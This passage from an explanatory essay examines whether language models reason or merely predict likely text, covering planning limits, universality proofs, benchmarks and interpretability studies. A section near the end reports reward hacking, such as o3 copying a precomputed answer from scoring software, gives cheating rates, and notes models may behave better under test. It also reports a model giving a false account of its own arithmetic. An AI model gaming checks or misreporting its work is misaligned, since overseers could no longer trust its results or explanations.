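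A small transformer managed three steps. The far larger GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B managed five after training on the task. Xu and colleagues couldn't train GPT-5.4 themselves, so they gave it examples in the prompt, and it managed seven with its written reasoning switched off.

Models trained on five-step puzzles could sometimes solve eight-step ones, but models trained on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. The models could therefore carry out longer plans than they could discover. Some kinds of training can make longer plans easier to discover. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which small transformers planned at least 15 steps ahead after training on a mixture of short and long puzzles. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the route backwards before answering, the models solved 20-step puzzles after only 20 updates to their weights.

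Writing helps because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many successive steps it can complete before it produces a token. A longer text gives each layer more to read but doesn't add layers. Once the model has written down an intermediate result, all the layers can use that result for the next token. A model with 100 layers has 100 successive stages of calculation before its first token and up to 100,000 by its thousandth. This partly answers Byrnes's doubt about eigenvectors. The remaining limits are how much text the model can use and how long it can run.

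### What universality proves

Two results from 2026 show how much a model can compute through this loop of writing and reading. Both use a Turing machine, a simple imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. A universal Turing machine can run any program that an ordinary computer can, given enough time.

Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, got Meta's Llama 4 to act as a universal computer. They translated a small universal machine into 1,857 rules for rewriting a string of symbols. Suppose the string is A B D and one rule is that A B produces C. The model receives A B and writes C, which is added to the end of the string. The model's window then moves past A, leaving B D C, so the model next receives B D. The researchers used an automated search to find a prompt that made Llama 4 follow every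 rule correctly, with no randomness in its choices. Repeating these steps can therefore run any program, provided the string can grow as long as necessary.

They did the same with untrained networks that had random weights. For these, they trained a separate codebook to translate the symbols into inputs the network happened to handle correctly. They conclude that training makes a language model easier to program but isn't the source of its computing power.

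Magen, Joshi and Vardi (2026) show in *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* that one artificial neuron can imitate any circuit of logic gates. The neuron multiplies earlier values by fixed weights, adds up the results and writes 1 if the total reaches a threshold or 0 if it doesn't. Each new value becomes part of its next input. After a fixed recoding of the original input, the neuron can imitate a circuit of s gates in a number of steps that grows with s², so a circuit of 1,000 gates takes on the order of a million steps. Circuits like these can carry out any program whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input.

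These proofs refute the claim that producing one token at a time rules out some kinds of calculation. They provide very little evidence about whether a model can solve problems. If a network with random weights is universal, universality can't be what separates a useful model from a useless one. A new laptop with no software is universal in the same sense, but it needs a program to do anything useful.

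Lewandowski and colleagues infer that when a language model fails a reasoning test, the cause is the prompt and not a limit on what the model can compute. That may be true, but the right prompt might have to contain the whole method of solution, which nobody knows for an unsolved problem.

Magen and colleagues also distinguish what a model can express from what it can learn. Their neuron can learn efficiently if its training examples include every intermediate value. Learning from final answers alone is intractable in general, assuming that some functions are as hard to undo as hash functions seem to be. Training text often includes worked solutions, which helps, but the first person to solve a problem has none to learn from.

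### Does a predictor have a goal?

In an interview with Patel in September 2025, Sutton argued that predicting text is not a goal in the world, because the prediction doesn't change what comes next. When Patel brought up models that learn by reinforcement to solve mathematics problems, Sutton accepted that such a model can have the goal of finding a proof. But he thought mathematics was a matter of calculation, whereas a learner has to discover from experience how the physical world behaves.

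Sutton is right about pretraining, but training on outcomes changes what counts as success. A bug that most programmers would write is a good prediction in pretraining, but in training on outcomes the model loses its reward if the bug makes the program fail its tests. Programming also falls somewhere between Sutton's two cases, because a program's behavior follows from its code, but programmers usually have to run the program to find out what it does.

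People still choose the tests used to recognize a solution. Roitblat calls a problem well-structured if it has a definite set of possible moves and a way to recognize a solution, and ill-structured if it doesn't. Chess is well-structured because both players know the legal moves and what counts as winning. Protecting Venice from flooding is ill-structured because someone first has to decide whether to raise the city, build barriers at the entrance to the lagoon or reduce the carbon in the atmosphere. Roitblat argues that people usually turn an ill-structured problem into a well-structured one before giving it to a computer, and that this is the harder part.

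Human inventors often start with someone else's goal too. Kelly wanted a replacement for vacuum tubes, and the physicists at Bell Labs worked on one. But when Shockley's amplifier did nothing, Bardeen had to work out for himself that he should ask about electron states at the crystal's surface. A model that trains only on questions with known answers gets little practice at working out what to ask.

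## How could one tell solving a problem from producing a probable answer?

A model that answers a question correctly may have worked the answer out, memorized it, or guessed it from the wording. Researchers try to find out which by changing the question in ways that would make a guesser, but not a solver, get it wrong. A model that passes many such tests is probably doing more than guessing, though one philosopher has argued that no amount of good conversation could prove that a machine is intelligent.

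### A machine with every answer stored

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagines programmers who write down every conversation that two people could type in an hour, keep those in which one side's replies make sense, and store them in a machine. Each time a judge types something, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random and types its next line. Its replies make sense whatever the judge types, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance. He compares it to a man who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once but is only passing each one's moves on to the other.

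Block concluded that whether a reply is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. He didn't think this ruled out machine intelligence. If engineers built a machine that could learn and solve problems by general methods, its intelligence would be its own, just as a person's is despite the work their parents put in.

Block estimated that his machine would have to store roughly 10^1,500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe, but he argued that it only had to be logically possible because he was attacking a definition of intelligence. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, put the size at about 10^17,500 branching points and also questioned whether the machine would be stupid. A computer could fill in the machine's table by running a program that models a human mind and recording its reply to every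 possible remark. The table would then be a faster version of that program, and McDermott saw no good reason to attribute thoughts to one and not the other.

Real language models are far too small to work like this. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^1,000, or about 10^4,699, possible texts of 1,000 tokens. Most of these are gibberish, but using Shannon's estimate of roughly one bit per letter, and assuming four or five letters per token, about 10^1,350 would be plausible English. A large model learns from something like 10^13 tokens, and a trillion weights of 16 bits each can hold only 1.6 × 10^13 bits. Nearly every long prompt is therefore new to the model. It has to generalize, which means treating the prompt as similar in some way to text it has learned from.

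That leaves open what kind of similarity it uses. A program that found the closest question in a textbook and swapped in the new names and numbers would also be generalizing. Mitchell describes a worse case in The Yale Review. A neural network classified photographs of skin lesions very accurately, but partly by detecting rulers, which often appeared next to malignant lesions.

Psychologists have dealt with this problem before. In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to do sums by tapping a hoof. When Oskar Pfungst had people ask questions without knowing the answers, the horse could no longer answer correctly. It had been responding to slight movements people made when the taps reached the right number. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell proposes testing AI with methods that psychologists use for babies and animals.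 Researchers can also look inside a network, but most of the dispute so far has been about tests of behavior like Pfungst's.

### Does it matter how common the answer is?

A system that works out its answers should do about as well when the right answer is an unusual sentence as when it is an ordinary one. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested this with simple ciphers that move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51 per cent of probable sentences but only 13 per cent of improbable ones. Other messages were ordinary sentences with one word replaced by an unlikely word of similar spelling. When decoding "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", GPT-4 changed "owl" to "own".

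This kind of mistake comes from combining what people usually write with what the cipher contains. Suppose "own" is 1,000 times as likely as "owl", which differs by one letter, at the end of that sentence. A decoder that misreads one letter in 100 has evidence of about 99 to 1 for "owl", so the odds still favour "own" by about 10 to 1. A decoder that misreads one letter in a million would favour "owl" by about 1,000 to 1. Both decoders take account of what is probable, but the better one has evidence strong enough to outweigh it. The gap in accuracy between common and uncommon answers therefore measures how much a system relies on guessing, and it can shrink gradually as the system improves.

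GPT-4 also did better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal difficulty. It could often multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it never correctly multiplied by 7/5 and added 31. It got 76 per cent of acronyms right when joining the first letters of words, but only 3 per cent when joining the second letters.

OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, got 99.9 per cent of the second-letter acronyms right. But *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that the model's accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable messages to 92 per cent for the most probable. It was clearly less accurate on rare tasks than on common ones only when the researchers made the tasks harder, for instance by asking it to sort words that all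 began with the letter i. Even on the easier versions, it used far more tokens on the rare kinds of cipher and acronym than on the common ones.

These models are now old, and a model that can run programs could decode such a cipher exactly with a few lines of code. A more recent test asked models to predict the output of real programs without running them. Each program has only one correct output, and a small mistake usually makes the answer wrong. According to *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 93 per cent of short outputs right when it reasoned at length and 46 per cent when it had to answer at once. For the values inside a program partway through a run, it got about 65 per cent right with reasoning and about 10 per cent without. Because writing out the steps helps so much, a test that forbids it may measure only a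 model's first guess.

People also accept invalid arguments because the conclusions are plausible. In 1983 Jonathan Evans and colleagues asked students whether the conclusions of arguments followed from the premises. The students accepted 71 per cent of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but only 10 per cent of those with unbelievable ones. People don't conclude from this that students can't reason, so it would be inconsistent to conclude it about a model that makes the same kind of error.

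### Do irrelevant details change the answer?

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 school mathematics problems into templates and made 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most of the 25 models did worse on these than on the originals. The researchers then added remarks that sounded relevant but weren't. In their best-known example, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

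Accuracy fell for every model on problems with such remarks, and by more than 65 per cent for Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini. Some models did no better even when shown eight worked examples of the same problem without the remark. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models were copying reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

The evidence from changing the numbers is weaker than it first seemed. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the same models and found a statistically reliable drop in only eight. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers, which explained about half of those drops. A pupil who knows how to solve a problem may still make more mistakes with 847 than with 8. But Długosz and colleagues did not test the problems with irrelevant remarks, so their criticism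 does not apply to the kiwi result.

The kiwi mistake seems to come from misjudging which details are relevant rather than from bad arithmetic. *DIMSUM* (2025) reports that even the older Llama 2 13B solved the problem when its prompt included an outline that separated the main events from background remarks. But the outline gave away much of the solution, since most of the puzzle is deciding that the small kiwis are background. A model might also fail because of the extra number and not because of what the remark suggests. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) separates these explanations by adding the same number in a remark that doesn't suggest any calculation.

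More recent models cope much better with irrelevant information. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026), irrelevant context badly hurt GPT-4o mini's performance on the same 100 problems, but not Gemini 2.5 Flash's. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) gave small models with downloadable weights a four-step deduction buried among irrelevant rules. Most were stable with 32 such rules, and at least three still got every answer right with 128. A 14-billion-weight DeepSeek model did worst, falling to 65 per cent with 64 rules. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), reasoning models wrote more and did worse when the irrelevant material resembled the question. The kiwi problem, which Mitchell still used in 2026 as an example of AI's unevenness, is better evidence about the models of 2024.

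The four models Golsefid tested had more trouble with questions that had no answer. They usually noticed when a problem left out a necessary fact, but when a problem rested on something impossible, all four tended to calculate an answer anyway.

Schoolchildren do this too. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble told pupils that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Of 97 pupils aged about seven to nine, 76 worked out an age from the numbers. School problems nearly always have an answer and rarely include irrelevant facts, so the children had learned to combine the numbers they were given, which normally works. A language model that learns from similar problems could easily pick up the same strategy. This supports the view that some models were matching patterns, but it also suggests that a child can match patterns at school and still learn to reason.

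### Can a model follow unfamiliar rules?

Martha Lewis and Mitchell tested models with puzzles about strings of letters. If abcd changes to abce, what should ijkl change to? People nearly always answer ijkm, and so did the models. Lewis and Mitchell then rearranged the alphabet. In one version, b and u swap places, so b follows t, and qrst should change to qrsb. Science News' *Why large language models aren’t headed toward humanlike understanding* reports that people still did well, while every GPT model in the experiment got worse. Mitchell thinks doing the right thing in a new situation is the core of understanding.

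Puzzles with an altered alphabet are a good test because a model that relied on the usual alphabet would answer qrsu, which is wrong and easy to tell from a random slip. But Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu replied in 2024 that the models might have understood the analogy and only failed to count positions in an unfamiliar alphabet. When the researchers let GPT-4 write and run code to do the counting, it solved the altered puzzles about as well as people did.

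Their reply shows that the GPT-4 system could handle the unfamiliar rule, at least with help. Whether that help should be allowed depends on what the test is for. A person can look back at the printed alphabet, and it would be odd to forbid that in a test of analogy. But a model that needs a program to find the letter after t has a weakness that could matter when no program is available.

### Is the problem really new?

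A model can seem more able than it is if its training data contains a test's answers or close variants of them, which is called contamination. Changing an old problem therefore doesn't always make it new. The Yale Review reports that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones. Researchers try to avoid contamination by writing new questions and keeping them private, or by training a model only on text from before a discovery.

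Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles with this distinction in mind. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then apply the same change to a new grid. Memorized facts are little use, since the puzzles rely on simple ideas such as counting, symmetry and objects that move. Chollet published the first version in 2019, and language models did badly on it for five years. In 2024 GPT-4o solved about 5 per cent of the private puzzles and o1-preview about 21 per cent. ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, published *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that September, when its website carried the line "New ideas still needed." In December, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76 per cent, or 88 per cent with much more computing power.

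OpenAI had trained o3 on most of the public practice puzzles. The rules allowed this, and the test puzzles were still new, but by Chollet's definition of intelligence, a good score counts for less after practice. In March 2025 a second version of the test came out, with puzzles that combine several rules, and the best models at first solved only a few per cent of them. In February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 85 per cent.

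The third version, from March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The player has to act to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, which is closer to what Roitblat and Sutton think other tests lack. When it came out, leading models scored below 1 per cent, while people could finish the games. Those models are now several releases old. The score also depends on how many actions a player takes compared with people, so a model can finish a game and still score low because it took too many.

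Newer models have also done well on problems from professional research. In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics that might each take a leading expert up to about a day. The model got 49 of the final answers right, at an average cost of less than three dollars each. Several of its answers looked wrong at first because the human solutions contained mistakes.

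Those cases are hard to explain as predictions of what an expert would write, since the experts had written something else. A lucky guess is also unlikely when the answer requires a long calculation. The model could still draw on methods from many physics books, as a physicist would. The main limitation is that the problems were well defined, and someone had already judged them solvable. Previously unsolved mathematical problems are a harder test, particularly when a computer can check the proof.

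### Did *The Illusion of Thinking* find a limit?

In June 2025 another group at Apple, including several of the researchers behind the kiwi problem, tested reasoning models on puzzles that become longer without needing any new ideas. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used the Tower of Hanoi among others. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a spare peg and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes

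2ⁿ − 1 moves

which is seven moves for three discs and 1,023 for ten. The models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, had to list every move. They did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Putting the method in the prompt made hardly any difference. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign that the models lacked a general ability to solve problems.

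Alex Lawsen published a reply within days, with Anthropic's Claude Opus as co-author. Lawsen pointed out that some of the larger river-crossing puzzles in the study had no solution, and that the researchers had marked models down for not solving them. Lawsen also argued that the longest lists of moves exceeded the models' output limits, and reported that models could write a short program to solve a Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs.

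The criticism of the river crossings is correct. The criticism about length is only partly right, because the models were already failing at around ten discs. At about ten tokens per move, the solution for ten discs takes some 10,000 tokens, well below the limit of 64,000. Writing the program is also weak evidence that a model can solve the problem, because thousands of textbooks contain that program.

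A better explanation is that small errors build up, as LeCun warns. A model that gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time would complete all 1,023 moves in about 36 per cent of attempts, and at 99 per cent per move it would almost never succeed. Accuracy would seem to collapse even though the model followed the right method throughout. This would also explain why supplying the method didn't help, since the errors would come from carrying it out. It doesn't explain why the models wrote less on the harder puzzles, which looks more like ending the attempt early.

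Later work found similar failures on other long, exact tasks. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) tested several models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, without tools. Their accuracy was high on short repetitive tasks but dropped sharply beyond a certain length. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 got about 40 per cent of the paper's artificial tasks right when it reasoned in text and over 90 per cent when it could hand the work to a program.

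Few people could dictate 1,023 moves without a mistake and without any discs to look at. To test whether someone understood the puzzle, we would normally give them three or four discs and ask why the method works. Shojaee and colleagues found a weakness in the models of early 2025 that matters to anyone who wants to rely on them for long calculations, but the finding is weak evidence that the models weren't solving the puzzles they got right.

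### Passing the check without doing the task

A verifier can also mislead, because a model may find a way to satisfy it without doing the work. In 2025, the research organization METR described a case in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a faster version of a program. Instead, o3 found the correct result that the scoring software had already calculated, and returned that.

Models still differ widely in how often they do this. The security company Gray Swan (December 2026), in *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published cheating rates across 25 scenarios:

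| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

If a model cheats in half of its runs, its pass rate is a poor measure of whether it can solve the task. The cheating rates apply to these 25 scenarios, and a model may cheat more or less often in ordinary use, especially if it can tell when it is being tested.

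When a model cheats by searching the scoring software for the answer, its behavior is hard to explain if models only produce probable human text, because few programmers would do that. It looks more like a search for whatever earns the reward. But it also means that a model can be good at solving problems and still not solve the one we gave it. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some tests hidden from the model and by reading its work as well as its score.

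### What each kind of test can tell us

| Criterion | What passing would show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The model is as accurate on uncommon answers as on common ones | It follows the evidence in the question, even against what people usually write | An easy task hides the difference, and people also fail |
| Irrelevant changes leave the answer alone | It can tell which facts matter | The new version may be harder for another reason, such as larger numbers |
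| It follows altered rules | It can set aside a familiar pattern | It may fail at a side task, such as counting letters |
| It solves new problems | It did not memorize the answer | The problem may closely resemble older ones, or developers may have trained on the same type |
| It stays accurate on long tasks | It can carry out a method reliably | Rare slips add up to a sudden collapse, and some puzzles may be impossible |
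| It passes without cheating | The score reflects the intended task | It may cheat in ways that nobody notices, or behave better when it recognizes a test |

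## What have models trained on prediction turned out to learn?

Two models can pass the same test by different methods, so researchers also examine the numbers a network calculates to produce its answer. They have found representations of a game board in one model and a street map in another. They have also found models whose nearly perfect predictions came from rules that failed when the task changed. Much of this evidence comes from small networks trained on a single kind of sequence, so that researchers know exactly what there was to learn.

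### Probes and interventions

Each layer of a network turns one list of numbers into another. A probe is a small program used to read a fact from such a list, usually by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results. Researchers run the network on thousands of inputs for which they know the fact, adjust the probe's weights until its readings are right, and then test it on new inputs.

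An accurate probe shows that the information is there, but the rest of the network may ignore it. Researchers test this with an intervention. Suppose they have found, for each street corner in a city, a pattern of numbers that becomes stronger when a taxi is at that corner. They can stop the calculation partway and replace the current list, h, with

h′ = h − β · (pattern for the old corner) + α · (pattern for the new corner)

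where α and β set the strength of the change. Then they let the remaining layers run. If the output now suits the new corner, the network was using that information.

### A board from a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "F5, D6, C3", without giving it the rules or pictures of the board. The legal moves depend on the colours of all the discs, and a single move can change many of them.

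The model's top prediction was almost always a legal move, even in games that began with an opening move the researchers had left out of training, so the model had not simply memorized games. Probes could read the contents of each square from the model's internal activations with an error rate below 2 per cent. When the researchers changed a disc in this internal representation of the board, the model's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board, even if no real game could have produced it.

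Li and colleagues needed a more complicated probe than the linear kind described above because they had asked whether each disc was black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that the model instead represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. When they used those categories, a linear probe worked, and they could change the model's representation of the board by adding a vector to its activations. A probe can therefore fail because researchers are looking for the information in a different form from the one the network uses.

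The choice of training games also mattered. A second version of Othello-GPT learned from championship games instead of random legal ones. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested both versions by replacing some of their moves with unexpected legal ones. The version trained on random games still produced legal games almost every time, while the championship version failed immediately. Good players avoid most of the positions that the rules allow, so predicting their games depends less on knowing all the rules. The championship set was also far smaller, which may explain part of the difference. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) lists about 133,000 championship games and 23.8 million random ones.

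### Rhymes, sums and line breaks

A commercial language model is much harder to examine. For *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic built a simplified stand-in for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Only a few of its units, called features, are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognizable idea, such as Texas or "say a capital city". The researchers traced how features influenced one another, then checked these links by changing the features in the original model.

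A review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes an experiment in which researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced those features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A stored link between "Dallas" and "Austin" could explain the original answer, but not the change to "Sacramento".

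The model also planned rhymes several tokens ahead, even though it writes only one token at a time. When the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line, and it then wrote a line that led up to that word. When the researchers suppressed those features, the line ended in "habit" instead.

To add 36 and 59, the model used two methods at once. One estimated the approximate size of the answer, while the other worked out from the 6 and the 9 that it had to end in 5. Together they gave 95. But when asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one. *How a LLM Thinks* classes this as a lack of metacognition. The explanation resembled what people write about addition, so anyone who relied on it would have been wrong about how the model calculated the answer.

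Planning ahead can also produce false reasoning. On a difficult calculation, the model started with an answer the user had suggested and worked backwards to find steps that would lead to it. A reader of Anthropic's *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* pointed out that this resembles choosing a rhyme before writing the line.

These are selected cases. Anthropic's researchers said their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Claude 3.5 Haiku had also been through post-training, so some of what it learned may not have come from prediction.

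*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how the same model predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, an ability more likely to have come from pretraining. Many documents have lines of a fixed width, so predicting their next token well requires predicting where the lines break. Suppose earlier lines are about 60 characters wide, the current one has reached 54, and the next word is "semiconductor". The word doesn't fit, so a line break will come first. To predict this, the model has to compute how much space the text takes up, because it receives tokens rather than letters.

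The model tracks how much of a line it has used by adding up the lengths of the tokens and storing the total as a position along a curve in a space of a few dimensions. Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier tokens, then "twist" this curve so that comparing it with the line width gives the space remaining. The model stores the remaining space and the length of the next word in perpendicular directions, like the two axes of a graph, so a straight line separates the words that fit from those that don't.

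Gurnee and colleagues confirmed this by changing the stored counts. They also found character sequences that disrupted the counting, much as an optical illusion misleads the eye. Scott Alexander cites this study in arguing against the idea that models merely predict tokens. The study does show that training on a simple prediction task can lead a network to develop a method of calculation, but counting characters is very different from inventing something.

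### The impossible map of Manhattan

A model can make legal moves without having learned much about the game. Vafa, Chen and colleagues imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which players keep going until the grid is full. A program that gives every column the same probability uses no information about the position, yet its moves are legal in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

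They therefore used stricter tests on models trained to predict the turns of taxi rides through Manhattan. Each training sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as north or south-east. The real street network had 4,580 intersections. Some models learned from the shortest routes, others from the shortest routes under simulated traffic, and others from random routes between the two points.

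One test compared two routes that brought a taxi to the same intersection, with the same destination still ahead. Since the taxi was in the same place, the model should have allowed the same continuations after either route. In another test, the researchers sometimes forced the taxi to take a random legal turn.

| Training routes | Number of routes | Score for treating two routes to one place alike | Valid rides with 10% of turns forced | Valid rides with 75% of turns forced |
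|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 2.9 million | 0.10 | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 31 million | 0.05 | 3% | 0% |
| Random | 91 million | 0.50 | 100% | 74% |

At least 96 per cent of each model's rides were valid when there were no detours. Vafa, Chen and colleagues then tried to draw the map implied by 6,400 rides from the model trained on random routes. They could fit its directions together only by adding impossible streets, including some labelled north-west that ran east and others that would need flyovers. They also drew a map from correct routes with random errors inserted at the model's error rate. That map was much closer to the real one, so random errors at that rate couldn't explain the result. They concluded that the models were very far from recovering the street map.

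Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the model behind that drawing and found an accurate map. They could identify 99.6 per cent of intersections with at least 90 per cent accuracy. Given the model's internal state for a taxi and a legal turn, a probe identified the correct next intersection 89 per cent of the time, even for intersections left out of the probe's training. In 200 test scenes, they changed the taxi's position in the model's internal state to a different intersection beside its destination. The model then gave the right turn from the new position 93 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent when they used the patterns of random intersections.

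The model predicted illegal turns mainly because it lost track of the taxi's position. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns. When the signal for the true position weakens, the pattern for a different intersection can become stronger, and the model becomes more likely to predict turns that are legal there. This happened most often late in rides that were still far from their destination. Such situations made up 0.1 per cent of the training data but 5.4 per cent of the test. Unlike the random errors in the earlier check, these mistakes depend on which intersections have similar patterns, which may be why they distorted the map so badly.

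When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the model's representation of its correct position after every turn, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. Success with frequent forced detours rose only from 63 to 72 per cent, so the model still navigated unreliably despite having a good map.

In the two models trained on the shortest routes, by contrast, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13 and 17 per cent of intersections. These models internally represented the direction of the destination, but little of the map. As with Othello, models learned less about the rules from efficient routes than from random ones, although there were also fewer efficient routes to learn from.

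### A different law for every galaxy

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler showed that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained those orbits with a law of gravity that also applies to falling objects and tides. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) asks whether a model that learned to predict orbits would also arrive at Newton's law.

They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each sequence listed the positions of a sun and its planets at regular intervals. The model predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly. To find out what law of force it implied, the researchers used these steps:

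1. They trained the model further on examples of the correct gravitational force, so that it gave a force instead of a position.
2. They asked it for the strength of the force at many points in new solar systems.
3. They ran symbolic regression, a search through possible formulas for a short one that matches a set of numbers. It could use the two masses, m₁ and m₂, and the distance between them, r.

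In Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r². When the researchers ran the same search on forces from a comparison model that had the true masses, positions and velocities, they found this law every time. For the transformer, they repeated the search on five random samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance.

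This is strong evidence that the model wasn't using Newton's law for the new task, but weaker evidence that it had five laws of its own. A formula search returns the best fit it finds even when the numbers follow no simple formula, so different samples can easily give different results. A planet's own mass has little effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so the model had little information about that part of the force. But it did have the distances, which three of the five formulas left out.

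*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the problem to how the earlier study had turned positions into tokens. The study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring bins were no more alike than those for opposite sides of the solar system. The model had to learn which bins were close together, and it did so only roughly. Without an accurate representation of positions, it could hardly calculate a force that depends on distance.

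Liu and colleagues gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added small errors during training so it would learn to cope with its own mistakes. When it could use 100 earlier positions, probes could read the dimensions of each ellipse almost perfectly but the force less accurately, so the model had learned something closer to Kepler's description. When it could use only the last two positions, probes could read the force almost perfectly but the dimensions less accurately.

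There is a mathematical reason for this. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last corrects for gravity. A model that has only two positions must calculate something very like the acceleration to predict the next one. The researchers' setup therefore made it hard for the model to avoid computing the force, but they still needed to know what to look for, since the model did not output a law.

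The version with 100 positions also predicted orbits better. Fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to small errors than calculating a force from two, so training to lower the loss did not favor Newton's method. A law of force becomes more useful than an ellipse when the same model also has to predict other motion, such as that of a falling stone or three stars orbiting one another. Vafa said in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* that people have made the transition from good predictions to world models "all the time". For planetary orbits, it took almost 80 years, from Kepler's first laws in 1609 to Newton's *Principia* in 1687, and Newton also had evidence from pendulums, tides and the Moon.

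### Does a different objective produce better maps?

A transformer can look back at every earlier token, so it doesn't have to keep a compact summary of the current situation. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) adds a second training task that encourages it to keep one. Besides predicting the next token, the transformer must learn internal states that let a small helper network predict the next state from only the current state and the next token. In theory, if the transformer did both tasks perfectly, each state would contain everything from the past that matters for predicting what comes next.

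They trained several networks on the random taxi routes:

| Training objective | Score for treating two routes to one place alike | Valid rides with 75% of turns forced | Effective number of dimensions used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 0.65 | 85% | 160 |
| Several tokens ahead | 0.64 | 95% | 58 |
| Next token and next internal state | 0.71 | 95% | 53 |

The new objective gave the most compact states and a map with fewer impossible streets. But ordinary training also did better than in the original taxi study, which reported scores of 0.50 and 74 per cent, probably partly because Teoh and colleagues went through the data six times instead of once. When Beckmann and colleagues compared networks of this kind, the extra task noticeably improved the internal record of which streets connect, but hardly changed success on their own detour test.

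The benefit was smaller still for ordinary language. When Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of text, the extra task raised average accuracy on standard tests only from 58.8 to 59.2 per cent, and it made the models slightly worse at predicting the next token. The task may help most when a short description, such as the taxi's position and destination, contains everything that matters, and few documents are that simple.

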